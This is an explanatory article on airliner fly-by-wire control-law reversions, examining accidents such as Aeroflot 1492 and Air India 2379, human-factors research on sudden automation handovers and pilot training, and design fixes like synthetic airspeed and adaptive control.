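Thirty-two seconds after the message appeared, a safety pilot sitting behind the student read it aloud. The instructor began using the trim wheel about four seconds later. The aircraft climbed to 1,590 feet, dived to 596 feet and then steadied. Both engines stopped on the approach, and the crew landed 150 metres short of the runway. There were only two minor injuries, but the aircraft was damaged beyond repair.

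Airbus had classified the loss of both elevators as hazardous rather than catastrophic, after flight tests that included landing in mechanical backup. Its training programme recommended practising mechanical backup only in cruise, because Airbus considered the failure too unlikely to justify training during approach and landing. The instructor had more than 13,000 hours on the A320 but had never practised mechanical backup during take-off.

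The backup computers had worked as designed, so the investigators called their behaviour a design weakness rather than a failure. Airbus's safety assessment did not cover the behaviour for the same reason. Airbus prohibited crews from resetting an elevator and aileron computer in flight after a pitch fault, and began changing the software of both those computers and the backup computers.

### Aeroflot 1492

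The crew of Aeroflot 1492 had much longer to adjust to a degraded mode. On 5 May 2019, lightning struck their Sukhoi Superjet 100, a Russian fly-by-wire airliner, about five minutes after it left Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport for Murmansk. The autopilot disconnected, the radio became unreliable, and the flight controls went into direct mode, the Superjet's counterpart to direct law. An alert informed the crew of the change. The captain turned back and flew by hand for more than 20 minutes.

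The Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates air accidents in Russia, described the landing in an interim report in 2019. The aircraft was above its maximum landing weight. The captain moved the stick by large amounts in both directions, and the aircraft hit the runway at about 2.5 g and bounced. It came down on its nose wheel at almost 6 g, bounced higher and hit the runway a third time. The landing gear broke, fuel spilled and the aircraft caught fire, killing 41 of the 78 people on board.

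In 2023, a Russian court sentenced the captain to six years in prison. The defence had argued that the aircraft did not respond properly to the controls. The recorded bounces alone cannot show whether that is true, because large stick movements could have caused a poor response or been a reaction to one. Either way, the crew knew which mode they were in but had to land an aircraft that handled differently from what they were used to.

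### Air India 2379

On 4 August 2026, an Air India A320 flying from Phuket to Delhi at 36,000 feet registered a loss of pressure in all three hydraulic systems, which power the control surfaces. A change of control law could not have solved this failure. The elevators and ailerons did not respond for about four seconds. The nose rose, and the first officer pushed the stick fully forward with "no direct response", according to an Airbus analysis described in The Express Tribune's *Air India A320 briefly lost key flight controls, Airbus analysis shows* (2026).

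The Air India A320 climbed 372 feet and then dropped to 292 feet below its cruising height, throwing people against the overhead bins and injuring 24. The autopilot disconnected and a stall warning sounded for two seconds, according to the official preliminary findings reported in Oman Observer's *Air India A320 issued stall warning when seatbelt signs off* (2026). Airbus's analysis put the three failures within two seconds and the recovery at seven seconds, according to Telangana Today (2026), while the official investigators put the failures within four seconds. The crew landed safely in Delhi.

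Mechanical backup, like every electrical law from normal to direct, relies on hydraulic pressure to move the control surfaces. The Estonian investigators note that an A320's trim wheel can move the stabiliser only if at least one of two particular hydraulic systems is working. If the aircraft lost all hydraulic pressure, the crew could not move the control surfaces until the pressure returned.

It is uncertain whether hydraulic power did disappear. Airbus asked for tests of the hydraulic systems and of the sensors and switches that monitor them, and said the wiring might need checking. A false signal of low pressure could perhaps have led the computers to stop driving surfaces that still had power.

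India's investigators released their preliminary report on 4 September and reclassified the event from a serious incident to an accident, according to Outlook Business' *Air India A320 Issued Stall Warning as Hydraulics Failed, Injuring 24*. Open Magazine's *Four Seconds, Three Hydraulic Failures, One Non-Negative Drug Test* (2026) reports that the loss of pressure remained unexplained. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report VT-EXO* describes its information as subject to change.

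### Flights that ended well

On 4 November 2010, an engine burst on Qantas flight 32, an A380, a few minutes after it left Singapore for Sydney. Debris cut wiring and hydraulic lines in the wing, and the flight controls went into alternate law. Australian investigators found that the crew spent about 50 minutes working through the failure messages. The crew checked how the aircraft handled before landing back at Singapore about an hour and three-quarters after the engine failed. None of the 469 people on board were hurt.

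The Qantas 32 crew had advantages that few others have, with five pilots in the cockpit, an aircraft that stayed controllable, and usable speed indications. The flight is also well known only because the engine failure was spectacular. A reversion that ends in a normal landing usually leaves at most a maintenance entry.

The Tallinn aircraft went into alternate law four times in the hours before its accident. Each time, the crew restored normal law by resetting one or two computers. If the instructor had stopped after the fourth time, probably none of these events would have become public.

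Calculating how often a reversion leads to an accident requires knowing how many reversions occur. Airlines and manufacturers could count them from recorded flight data, but few figures are public. Pilots' reports are a poor substitute because they can miss faults. In the week before the AirAsia accident, pilots reported two rudder limiter faults on that aircraft, but its automatic records showed at least nine.

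Accident reports cannot show how often reversions lead to accidents, because investigators select flights by outcome. If 1,000 reversions led to two accidents, and investigators examined both accidents and five of the 998 safe flights, accidents would make up 29% of the investigated cases but only 0.2% of all reversions. Someone who relied on the investigated cases would overestimate the risk by a factor of about 140.

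The same selection makes it hard to tell which crew errors matter. None of the 13 crews in the BEA's comparison for Air France 447 applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and all of them landed. Someone who knew only about the accident would greatly overestimate how well the failure to apply the procedure explains it.

### Common patterns and exceptions

On XL Airways 888T and Air France 447, the automatic trim had moved the stabiliser far nose-up by the time the pilots needed to lower the nose. It stayed there for different reasons. Air France 447's automatic trim was still working, while the XL Airways crew had lost theirs and needed to turn the trim wheel by hand. AirAsia 8501 had a similar problem with its rudder, which the failed computers left deflected. The pilots had to counter the deflection without knowing it was there.

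The XL Airways and Tallinn crews both had in front of them a message to trim by hand. Neither crew acted on it at first, and the instructor at Tallinn trimmed by hand only after someone read the message aloud. Pilots of these aircraft almost never touch the trim wheel in normal flight, so they are not used to relying on it in an emergency.

Successful resets also made a recurring fault seem manageable on AirAsia 8501 and at Tallinn. Each reset restored the lost function without fixing the cause. The AirAsia crew then tried a more drastic reset, and the Tallinn crew kept flying with one computer already out.

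A shortage of time explains some of the outcomes but not all of them:

| Flight | Degraded state | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Air India 2379 | No response from elevators or ailerons | About 4 seconds until control returned |
| Tallinn | Mechanical backup in pitch | 18 seconds until the aircraft hit the runway |
| XL Airways 888T | Direct law, then alternate law in pitch | About a minute from stall warning to impact |
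| AirAsia 8501 | Alternate law | Nearly 4 minutes until impact |
| Aeroflot 1492 | Direct mode | More than 20 minutes until landing |
| Qantas 32 | Alternate law | About 1 hour 45 minutes until landing |

AirAsia 8501 had more than 30,000 feet of height and lost all of it because the crew did not recognise the stall. Extra pilots helped on Qantas 32 and at Tallinn, but they do not explain the outcomes either, because XL Airways 888T also had a third pilot in the cockpit, though the three had never flown together.

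Aeroflot 1492 differs most from the other cases. Its crew knew which mode they were in, had time to prepare and did not stall. Better annunciation might have helped on XL Airways 888T, but the Aeroflot captain needed practice at landing in direct mode.

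## Why do people handle sudden handovers badly, and what helps?

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the consequences for operators of industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. The operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it cannot cope. By then something is usually wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual, but the automation has taken away the daily practice that maintains it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

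Most autopilots still hand over control suddenly. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy, 2020) points out that an autopilot that disengages when it becomes ineffective may bring the pilot back in at the worst possible time.

A handover can go wrong because the pilot has lost track of what the aircraft is doing, is startled or surprised, has lost a skill, or trusts the wrong thing. These problems often occur together in accidents, but they need different remedies.

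### Out of the loop

Situation awareness, a person's understanding of what a system is doing and will probably do next, takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects without warning has to act before building that awareness.

Endsley and Kiris studied this problem in 1995 with a navigation task that a computer program partly or fully took over. When the program failed, low situation awareness went along with slower decisions. The loss of awareness depended on how much control people had kept while the program was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from actively working with information to passively receiving it. Their experiment measured navigation decisions, so it does not show how many seconds a pilot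 would need to regain control of an aircraft.

A later meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or also took over later stages. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The table gives the average rank correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1.

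| Measure | Correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Performance after a return to manual control | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24, not statistically significant |

The costs seemed most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. An autopilot is well past that point.

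Rank correlations show the direction of an effect but not its size in seconds or errors, and some of the experiments found no loss of performance after a return to manual control. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ from simple systems in kind, not just in degree.

Telling pilots to monitor more carefully is unlikely to solve the problem. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) found that diligence led to failures in a practical monitoring task, as did distraction and daydreaming.

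Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously instead of degrading gracefully. The A330's change to alternate law is only partly obvious, because it sets off a chime and a caution light but leaves the pitch handling almost unchanged.

### Startle and surprise

Startle is a bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a loud alarm. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expected and what happened, and even a slow, quiet event can cause it. The acute stress of being startled may make a pilot think and fly less well for a while. A surprised pilot has to find a new explanation for the situation before choosing the right action.

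NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and two airline pilots tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in simulated emergencies. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies took the form they knew from training. When the same emergencies were presented in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. A pilot can therefore pass a drill without being ready for an unfamiliar version of the same failure. But the unfamiliar versions may also have been harder to recognise, so surprise may not explain the whole difference.

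In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) taught 20 airline pilots the FAA's stall recovery steps and had them practise in a simulator. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once after being warned and once without warning. Each time, a strong tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the trim moved nose-up.

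For the surprise version, the researchers told the pilots that a new part of the experiment, about spatial disorientation, had begun. They also asked for a motion sickness rating just as the stall started, so that the pilots would look away from their instruments. Some pilots had the surprise version first and others second.

| Measure | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the autothrottle before using the controls | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
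| Lowered the nose before making large roll or rudder inputs | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed enough to stop the stall warning and avoid another | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used nose-down trim | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average time to first control input | 2.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds |
| Average height lost | 1,508 feet | 1,693 feet |

No pilot met more of the four criteria when surprised than when not surprised, but all recovered without a large loss of height. Their average surprise rating rose from 1.4 to 8.4 out of 10, while startle rose from 1.2 to 4.3 and anxiety barely changed. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of surprise than of fear.

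The pilots who expected the stall took about two seconds to respond, the minimum in the FAA's guidance for manual flight, and the surprised pilots took twice as long. This comparison is rough because the researchers started timing when the tailwind began, before the pilots had much to notice, and the surprised pilots were looking away.

Pilots in a simulator usually expect something to go wrong. The deception largely prevented this, since all 20 said they had not expected an upset at that point. But they had practised stall recovery earlier in the same session and were in no danger. An airline pilot who stalls at night, years after last practising recovery, would probably do worse.

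*Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees*, a newer simulator study, gave trainees unexpected events of low and high urgency. One experiment used a single-engine aircraft, and another used a less familiar twin-engine aircraft. This design can isolate the effect of urgency within each experiment, but it cannot separate unfamiliarity from difficulty because a twin is also more complicated to fly.

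*Human Contributions to Safety Data Testbed Flight Simulation Study* instead used airline crews and based its scenarios on real cases in which pilots had coped well with a disturbance. This helps correct for accident investigators' focus on failures. However, the crews received a detailed synopsis and had time to brief before each scenario, so the study is better suited to showing how prepared crews adapt than how crews react to a sudden handover.

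### Which skills fade?

Bainbridge expected manual and mental skills to deteriorate without use. An operator who has mostly been monitoring may make a process swing back and forth around its target, and then be unable to tell whether the fault or the corrections are causing the swings.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found a large difference between the two kinds of skill. They tested 16 airline pilots, averaging nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Although only two said they ever practised without the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director, the group's instrument scanning and handling were rusty but not lost.

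The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight. Without the flight management computer, 15 of the 16 could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, six then flew the wrong heading, and only one completed the exercise without a navigation error.

The researchers also blocked the simulated aircraft's pressure sensors so that every airspeed display was wrong, and secretly disabled the warnings that would normally have identified the failure. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, and 15 worked out what it was, but 15 followed the false airspeed until the stall warning went off. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had at most two stall warnings, and the other half had four to 13.

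In this exercise, the pilots had less trouble noticing a failure than acting on it in time. Conditions were harder than on most flights because the other pilot in the cockpit was working with the researchers and gave no advice.

About every two minutes during the rest of the session, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without a flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more had more stall warnings in the airspeed exercise, with a correlation of 0.76. This fits the idea that diagnostic skill fades in pilots who don't follow what the automation is doing. But this is a correlation among 16 people, and the pilots whose minds wandered more may have been weaker at diagnosis to begin with.

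All 16 pilots in the experiment had trained extensively on basic instruments early in their careers, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings about manual skill may not hold if future pilots get less of that training. Bainbridge had raised the same concern in 1983, when former manual operators were still running the new automated plants. The experiment also tested pilots on handling they knew, so it doesn't show how well they would land an aircraft whose handling had changed, as the crew of Aeroflot 1492 had to do.

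### Trusting the wrong thing

People stop checking a system that has worked well for a long time. Bainbridge thought that making the system fail more often to keep them alert would be a mistake, because they would then stop trusting it.

More suspicion of automation would not always help. In one exercise in the 747 study, the pilot's own altimeter lagged, but the flight director and the other altimeters were correct. Twelve of the 16 pilots ignored the flight director and followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. They included all five who did not check another altimeter. On Air France 447, by contrast, the flight director was misleading and the pilot flying probably followed it. Always trusting or always distrusting the flight director would have failed in one of these cases, but comparing it with independent instruments could have helped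 in both.

Pilots can also rely on a protection that is no longer active. This is partly mode confusion, but training can contribute. The airline that operated AirAsia 8501 had cited a manual that described upset recovery training as unnecessary on an Airbus with flight envelope protection.

### Practising stalls and upsets

Upset prevention and recovery training teaches pilots to avoid and recover from stalls and extreme attitudes. In the FAA's stall recovery procedure, the pilot first disconnects the autopilot and autothrottle, then lowers the nose until the signs of the stall disappear. The pilot then levels the wings and adds thrust.

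The case for teaching stall recovery is strong, since neither the Air France 447 crew nor the AirAsia crew recovered from their stalls. But the surprise experiment shows that knowing the steps is not enough. When surprised, only six of its 20 pilots lowered the nose before making large roll or rudder inputs, although they had practised the steps that day. Their practice was brief, so Landman and colleagues could not rule out that fully proficient pilots would perform well even when surprised.

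How pilots practise may matter too. Landman (2023) compared pilots who flew the simulator into a stall themselves with pilots who started from a paused situation and had to recover at once. In a later surprise test, the pilots who had felt the stall develop pushed the nose down less aggressively, though they also felt more time pressure. They were somewhat better at recognising the signs of a stall, but the difference was just short of statistically significant. Landman concludes that letting a stall develop is useful practice, even though the procedure is to recover immediately.

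Ground simulators cannot reproduce all the sensations of flight. In *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* (2026), one pilot estimated that training convincingly recreated bodily illusions only 10% to 15% of the time.

### Making training less predictable

Researchers from the group that ran the surprise experiment also tested whether unpredictable practice helps. Twenty airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft. Ten knew what would fail and repeated nearly identical runs. For the other ten, the researchers mixed up the failures, varied their timing and the wind, and at first said only that something would go wrong.

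All the pilots then faced a combination of failures they had not practised. One engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air.

The pilots also had to deal with a fault unrelated to their practice, an airspeed display that drifted further and further below the true speed. The two groups did about equally well, taking around two minutes on average to identify the problem. Unpredictable practice seems to have taught the pilots to handle uneven thrust in new situations, but there was no sign that it made them better at handling surprises in general. The groups were small, and because the tests came soon after the practice, the benefit might fade.

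This is still the best evidence for any of the remedies, because the researchers compared two kinds of training and tested both groups on the same unexpected event. Varying a scenario also costs an airline little if it is already paying for the simulator session.

### Flying by hand

Airlines can let pilots switch off the autopilot on ordinary flights. Bainbridge similarly suggested that plant operators control the process by hand for a short part of each shift.

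Casner and colleagues think that flying without the autopilot but with the flight director on is probably not enough to keep instrument scanning sharp, because the flight director shows the pilot which way to steer. They recommend some practice without it. In the 747 study, 11 of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes flew this way, with only the autopilot off. However, Casner and colleagues found no significant link between recent practice and performance on the arrival or approach, so their results do not show that more hand-flying would have helped.

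Hand-flying in normal law also does little to prepare pilots for a reversion, because the computers are still helping. Pilots need a simulator to get used to direct law. Hand-flying doesn't teach them to diagnose a failure either, and that skill seems to fade most. Casner and colleagues suggest more frequent practice at diagnosis and navigation, possibly on simple computer-based simulators, which would be much cheaper than a full cockpit.

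### Stabilise first, then diagnose

A pilot can respond usefully to a failure before understanding it. Bainbridge suggested that people could "buy time" with responses practised until they were automatic, and work out the cause afterwards. The pitch and thrust settings for unreliable airspeed work this way, keeping the aircraft flying safely whatever the cause.

The 13 crews who lost airspeed data before Air France 447 provide some indirect support for this approach. Most of them held a normal cruise attitude or descended, and all landed safely. The approach works only if the same first response is safe for every likely cause and the pilot has time to make it. On XL Airways 888T, full thrust, then a standard response to a stall, made the nose harder to lower.

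Some training programmes teach pilots a short memorised routine for collecting themselves after a shock. Groen, van Paassen and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, point out that people had proposed such routines before anyone had tested how pilots performed after using them. Their experiment used a small propeller aircraft with a single pilot, so it could not show how two airline pilots would share the work. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, in *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, interviewed ten airline pilots about one such method, which can show whether pilots find it practical but not whether they fly better with it.

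### More failures than anyone can practise

No training programme can include every combination of failures. Suppose an aircraft has 50 single failures worth practising. They form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. A pilot who practised 16 pairs a year would need about 77 years to cover every pair.

Checklists have the same limit. In a review for the FAA, *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that modern aircraft have too many possible states for anyone to write a response to each. Crews therefore have to improvise at times. Bainbridge found it ironic that employers train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point to training, procedures and design, arguing that they would rarely work without the human variability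 they are meant to control.

Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of a specific response to each fault. The propeller aircraft experiment partly supports this, since pilots whose practice had been unpredictable coped with a combination of failures that was new to them. But they had already practised the principles involved in both failures, and their training gave them no measurable advantage when the airspeed reading was false.

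This suggests organising practice for reversions around the functions an aircraft can lose, such as automatic trim or stall protection. There are far fewer of these functions than failures that can remove them, so a pilot could practise losing each one at unexpected moments, including during a landing, without rehearsing every fault that might cause the loss. No experiment described here has tested this approach with airline crews in degraded control laws.

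## Can the step down be made smaller?

Training can prepare pilots to fly without automatic trim or stall protection, but designers can also make the aircraft keep more of these functions after a failure. Much of their recent work concerns airspeed, because many reversions begin with blocked pitot probes.

### Calculating airspeed from lift

The lift equation links speed to angle of attack, so a computer can solve it for speed. Lift equals the load factor n times the weight W, which gives

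V = √(2nW / (ρ₀ × S × C_L))

Using ρ₀, the density of air at sea level, gives a result close to what an airspeed indicator would show, apart from a correction at high Mach numbers. Accelerometers measure n, the weight comes from the loading figures minus the fuel burned, and C_L is calculated from the angle of attack.

For a 200-tonne airliner with a wing area of 360 square metres, flying level at an angle of attack that gives a C_L of 0.45, the formula yields a speed of 141 metres per second, or 273 knots. If the angle-of-attack vane reads half a degree low and C_L changes by 0.1 per degree, the computer will use 0.40 and get 290 knots. On approach, where C_L might be 1.5, the same vane error adds less than 3 knots. So the estimate is least accurate in fast cruise, where ice crystals tend to block the probes.

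Anything that changes the lift at a given angle of attack also affects the calculated speed. SmartCockpit's *Boeing 787 flight instruments* warns that the 787's calculated speed varies when the crew manoeuvres, uses the speed brakes or changes configuration, for example by moving the flaps.

### Airbus's digital backup speed

Airbus's older backup speed scale, which helped the Malaysia Airlines crew whose probes were covered, shows coloured bands instead of a number. Barthe (2007) describes it as optional on the A320, A330 and A340. Crews can use it only below 25,000 feet, so it would not have helped at Air France 447's cruising altitude. They also have to switch off all three air data references first, as the Malaysia Airlines crew did.

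The newer digital backup speed works at all altitudes. In *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight*, Airbus gives its accuracy as ±15 knots, and the display crosses out the last digit as a reminder of this. Each pilot has a button to show or hide it, so the crew can return to the normal speed display when the ice clears. An improved procedure on the message screen shows the state of each speed source and which one to use.

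A 15-knot error in the backup speed matters little when a blocked probe is reading 175 knots too low, as in the BEA's example. But on Air France 447, the red overspeed band began only about ten knots above normal cruising speed, and a crew flying that close to the limit could not rely on the backup speed to stay below it.

The computers also use the estimate to check the remaining air data, which lets the autopilot, flight director and autothrust survive more failures:

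| Speed information left | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| One air data source | All three disconnect | All three stay available, but not automatic landing |
| Digital backup speed only | All three disconnect | They follow only targets the crew selects; no automatic landing |
| None | All three disconnect | With flaps and landing gear up, they hold height and heading, and autothrust aims for the middle of the flight envelope |

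If this had worked as described, the pilots of Air France 447 would not have had to take over by hand when the probes iced up.

The A350 goes further and automatically removes a faulty source from the pilots' displays. Airbus' *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* (2025) adds that the engines can supply another estimate of airspeed, since debris affects them less than it affects a pitot tube.

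### More help in alternate law

Airbus has also been adding alerts and protections to alternate law since 2020. The main one limits how far the pilot can raise the nose when the flaps and landing gear are up. The maximum pitch angle varies with altitude and depends on whether the pilot keeps pulling or has released the stick. Iced pitot probes barely affect the pitch and altitude data this limit uses, because the inertial units measure pitch and the altitude error is only a few hundred feet.

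The limit slows the loss of speed, but it does not limit angle of attack, so the aircraft can still stall. In *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026), a brochure for airlines, Airbus describes the function as "delaying a potential stall situation". On Air France 447, a delay might have given the airspeed readings time to recover and the crew time to work out what was happening. It would not have helped once the aircraft was falling with an angle of attack above 40°.

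Other changes address problems from earlier accidents. According to Airbus' *Digest of available enhancements* (2024), suitably equipped A320s now keep the stall warning active at any airspeed in flight, so it should no longer stop in a deep stall as it did on Air France 447. A red "STALL STALL" message accompanies the sound. In alternate and direct law, a voice calls "BANK BANK" when the bank angle exceeds 45°. AirAsia 8501 reached 54° before either pilot moved a stick.

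If both flight augmentation computers stop working, as they did on that flight, an upgraded A320 still enters alternate law but keeps its normal-law protections. Those protections may work less well.

### Boeing's synthetic airspeed

According to Wikiwand's *Synthetic air data system*, the 787 calculates its backup speed from angle of attack, inertial data, the lift coefficient and the aircraft's mass, which the system checks after take-off. If this speed differs greatly from the voted airspeed, the aircraft displays "AIRSPEED UNRELIABLE" and disconnects the autopilot.

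The ATSB's *Erratic airspeed indications, Boeing 787-8, VH-VKE* (2017) describes a case in which synthetic airspeed exposed an error but did not keep the aircraft in normal mode. On 21 December 2015, a Jetstar 787 was flying to Singapore at 40,000 feet north of Darwin when ice crystals affected all three pitot-static systems. The voted airspeed was erratic for about 17 seconds and twice dropped out for more than a tenth of a second, which was enough to trigger secondary mode.

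In those conditions, only a reset on the ground could restore normal mode. The crew set a known pitch and thrust, found that the speeds had recovered, and diverted to Darwin, flying by hand.

Boeing later changed the software so that airspeed data must be missing for longer before the aircraft reverts, but this means the aircraft can spend longer in normal mode without valid airspeed.

In a second change, Boeing limited how quickly the 787's control column can become lighter. The column lightens as measured airspeed falls, so if the measurement is falsely low, the pilot has a light column at high speed, when a large input could overload the structure. In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2016), the FAA cites three 787 flights on which the displayed speed suddenly fell far below the true speed. On one, the pilot pushed the nose down hard while the autopilot was still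 engaged. The FAA told crews to avoid abrupt inputs.

### Model-based fault detection

Comparing measured airspeed with an estimate from lift is a basic form of model-based fault detection. The computer predicts what a sensor should read from other measurements and a mathematical model of the aircraft, then calculates the difference, called a residual:

residual = measured value − predicted value

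If the residual stays large for long enough, the computer treats the sensor as faulty. Unlike voting, this check can catch sensors that agree with one another but are all wrong.

Suppose an aircraft accelerates in level flight from 250 to 300 knots. The lift equation requires C_L to fall by about 31%, say from 0.50 to 0.35, so the angle of attack should fall by about 1.5°. If two vanes have frozen, as on Lufthansa 1829, their readings will not change, and each will have a residual of 1.5°.

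Wind makes the method harder to use, because a gust can change airspeed or angle of attack as suddenly as a fault can. Wan and Keviczky (2016), in *Implementation of real-time moving horizon estimation*, include the wind in their model and limit it to plausible values. Their program repeatedly searches for the aircraft motion and wind that best fit recent measurements. A fault shows up as a mismatch that no plausible wind could explain.

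This search takes a lot of computing power for a flight control computer, so the researchers simplified it and built it from Airbus's standard software blocks. It worked in simulations at various speeds and altitudes and in various manoeuvres, but success in simulation doesn't show that it is ready for airline service.

Some aircraft already use simpler checks. The A380 compares the movement of its actuators with a model to detect control surfaces that are oscillating because of a fault. An A330-900 with a 2025 software change compares airspeed with groundspeed during take-off and rejects an air data source if they differ by more than 30 knots. Airbus developed this check after the take-off with covered probes. The ATSB (2022) pointed out that the A330 had no audible alert for such a failure at the time. If covered probes read almost zero, the check should trigger at a groundspeed of roughly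 30 knots, early enough for the aircraft to stop safely.

Researchers are also looking for airspeed estimates that do not depend on angle of attack. *Airspeed estimation for UAVs using only propeller feedback* (2025) describes how to calculate a drone's airspeed from its propeller's power and rotation rate, without a model of the whole aircraft.

### Adaptive and reconfigurable control

Reconfigurable control uses whatever still works, for example by steering with the remaining surfaces after one has jammed. Airliners already do this in ways engineers planned in advance, such as passing control of the elevators from one computer to another. Adaptive control adjusts the control law during flight, so it can cope with changes nobody planned for.

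In a simple adaptive law for roll, the pilot's command is r and the computer sends θ × r to the ailerons, with θ starting at 1. The computer also calculates how fast a healthy aircraft would roll and subtracts this from the measured roll rate to get an error e. It then adjusts θ continuously:

rate of change of θ = −γ × e × r

The constant γ sets how fast θ adapts. If damage halves the effect of the ailerons, the aircraft rolls too slowly, e has the opposite sign to r, and θ rises towards 2. When θ reaches 2, the aircraft responds to the stick as it did before the damage.

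When the pilot is not commanding a roll, r is zero and θ does not change, so the control law has not yet adapted when the pilot makes the first large input after a failure. The method also relies on correct measurements. If the roll-rate sensor reads half the true value, the same rule doubles the command to healthy ailerons. Adaptive control is therefore better suited to damaged surfaces than to the false air data that caused many of the reversions in earlier sections.

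Researchers have long studied adaptive flight control. An adaptive system contributed to the loss of an X-15 rocket aircraft and its pilot, Michael Adams, in November 1967. The system kept its gain too high as the aircraft dived, and the control surfaces, already swinging back and forth at their maximum speed, could not damp the motion. NASA later tested adaptive systems on a modified F-15 with simulated failures.

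*Control of Flight* (Lavretsky, 2026) describes a more cautious design from Boeing, which adds an adaptive part to a conventional controller. The adaptive part restores the controller's normal behaviour after a control failure or when the aircraft differs from the engineers' model. The design grew out of Vulture, a US military research programme, and work on very flexible aircraft. Lavretsky, a Boeing engineer, calls it "flight proven", but that is a much lower standard than routine use on airliners, which still rely on control laws fixed before flight.

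Certification is one likely obstacle to adaptive control laws. A test pilot can fly alternate law and grade it, but an adaptive law changes depending on what has happened earlier in the flight, so there are far more versions to test.

### The costs

If the vane in the first example froze, the formula would keep giving about 273 knots in level flight even if the aircraft slowed to 200. The pilots would see a steady, believable speed while approaching a stall. Frozen vanes could also make correct pitot readings look wrong. Airbus's use of engine data helps because engines and vanes are less likely to fail together.

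Extra logic can introduce new faults. The A320's pitch limit was introduced in L104, the software that Airbus recalled after the JetBlue pitch-down. EASA says a software update introduced the susceptibility, but no investigator has blamed the pitch limit itself. Aircraft that returned to the previous version presumably lost the limit, along with the protections that L104 preserved after both flight augmentation computers failed.

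The new take-off check on the A330-900 creates another unfamiliar situation, in which pilots could lift off in alternate law without knowing it. If the check finds several wrong airspeeds, the aircraft goes into alternate law immediately. Above 80 knots, however, the aircraft delays the alert until 1,500 feet to avoid distracting the crew during take-off.

"Alternate law" also now covers more combinations of protections. Depending on the aircraft, an A320 in alternate law may or may not have a pitch limit, and after certain failures it may keep nearly all the normal protections. Airbus encourages airlines with mixed fleets to upgrade the aircraft they can, and considers self-study or aided instruction sufficient training. That is probably enough to learn what a new display means, but a pilot under stress may not remember which version of alternate law the aircraft has.

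A smoother reversion can also hide a problem, as Bainbridge warned about automation in general. The 787 drops one faulty pitot source without notifying the pilots, according to The Points Guy's *Why pilots need airspeed indications*. An autopilot that stays on after losing two or three air data sources may eventually disconnect when the pilot has even less information. Still, keeping it on gives the crew time to diagnose the failure before they have to fly by hand. The tradeoff seems worthwhile if the aircraft clearly indicates what it has lost, as Airbus's new speed messages are meant to do.

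### Have these changes improved outcomes?

There is little evidence so far that such upgrades have prevented accidents. Airbus says its upgrades have reduced losses of the autopilot after system failures by 70%, but does not explain how it calculated this. The figure also measures only how often crews have to take over, not the outcomes of those flights.

Many aircraft do not have the upgrades yet. Airbus has described the digital backup speed as available on all its aircraft since 2021, but its 2026 brochure gives the share actually equipped:

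| Upgrade | A320 family | A330 |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot that survives more failures | 52% | 25% |
| Digital backup speed | 31% | 11% |
| Pitch limit in alternate law | 20% | 0% |

The 20% may be aircraft with a newer type of elevator and aileron computer, which AeroMorning reported was not part of the L104 recall.

The Jetstar flight's safe outcome does not show that synthetic airspeed made the difference, because all 13 of the earlier A330 and A340 flights that the BEA studied also ended safely. Accident counts will not settle the question soon either, because these events are rare. Airbus reports no fatal loss-of-control accidents on its aircraft in the past ten years and about one significant upset every two years. Even if every aircraft had the upgrades and they halved the upset rate, there would still be a 71% chance of at least one upset in the next five years.

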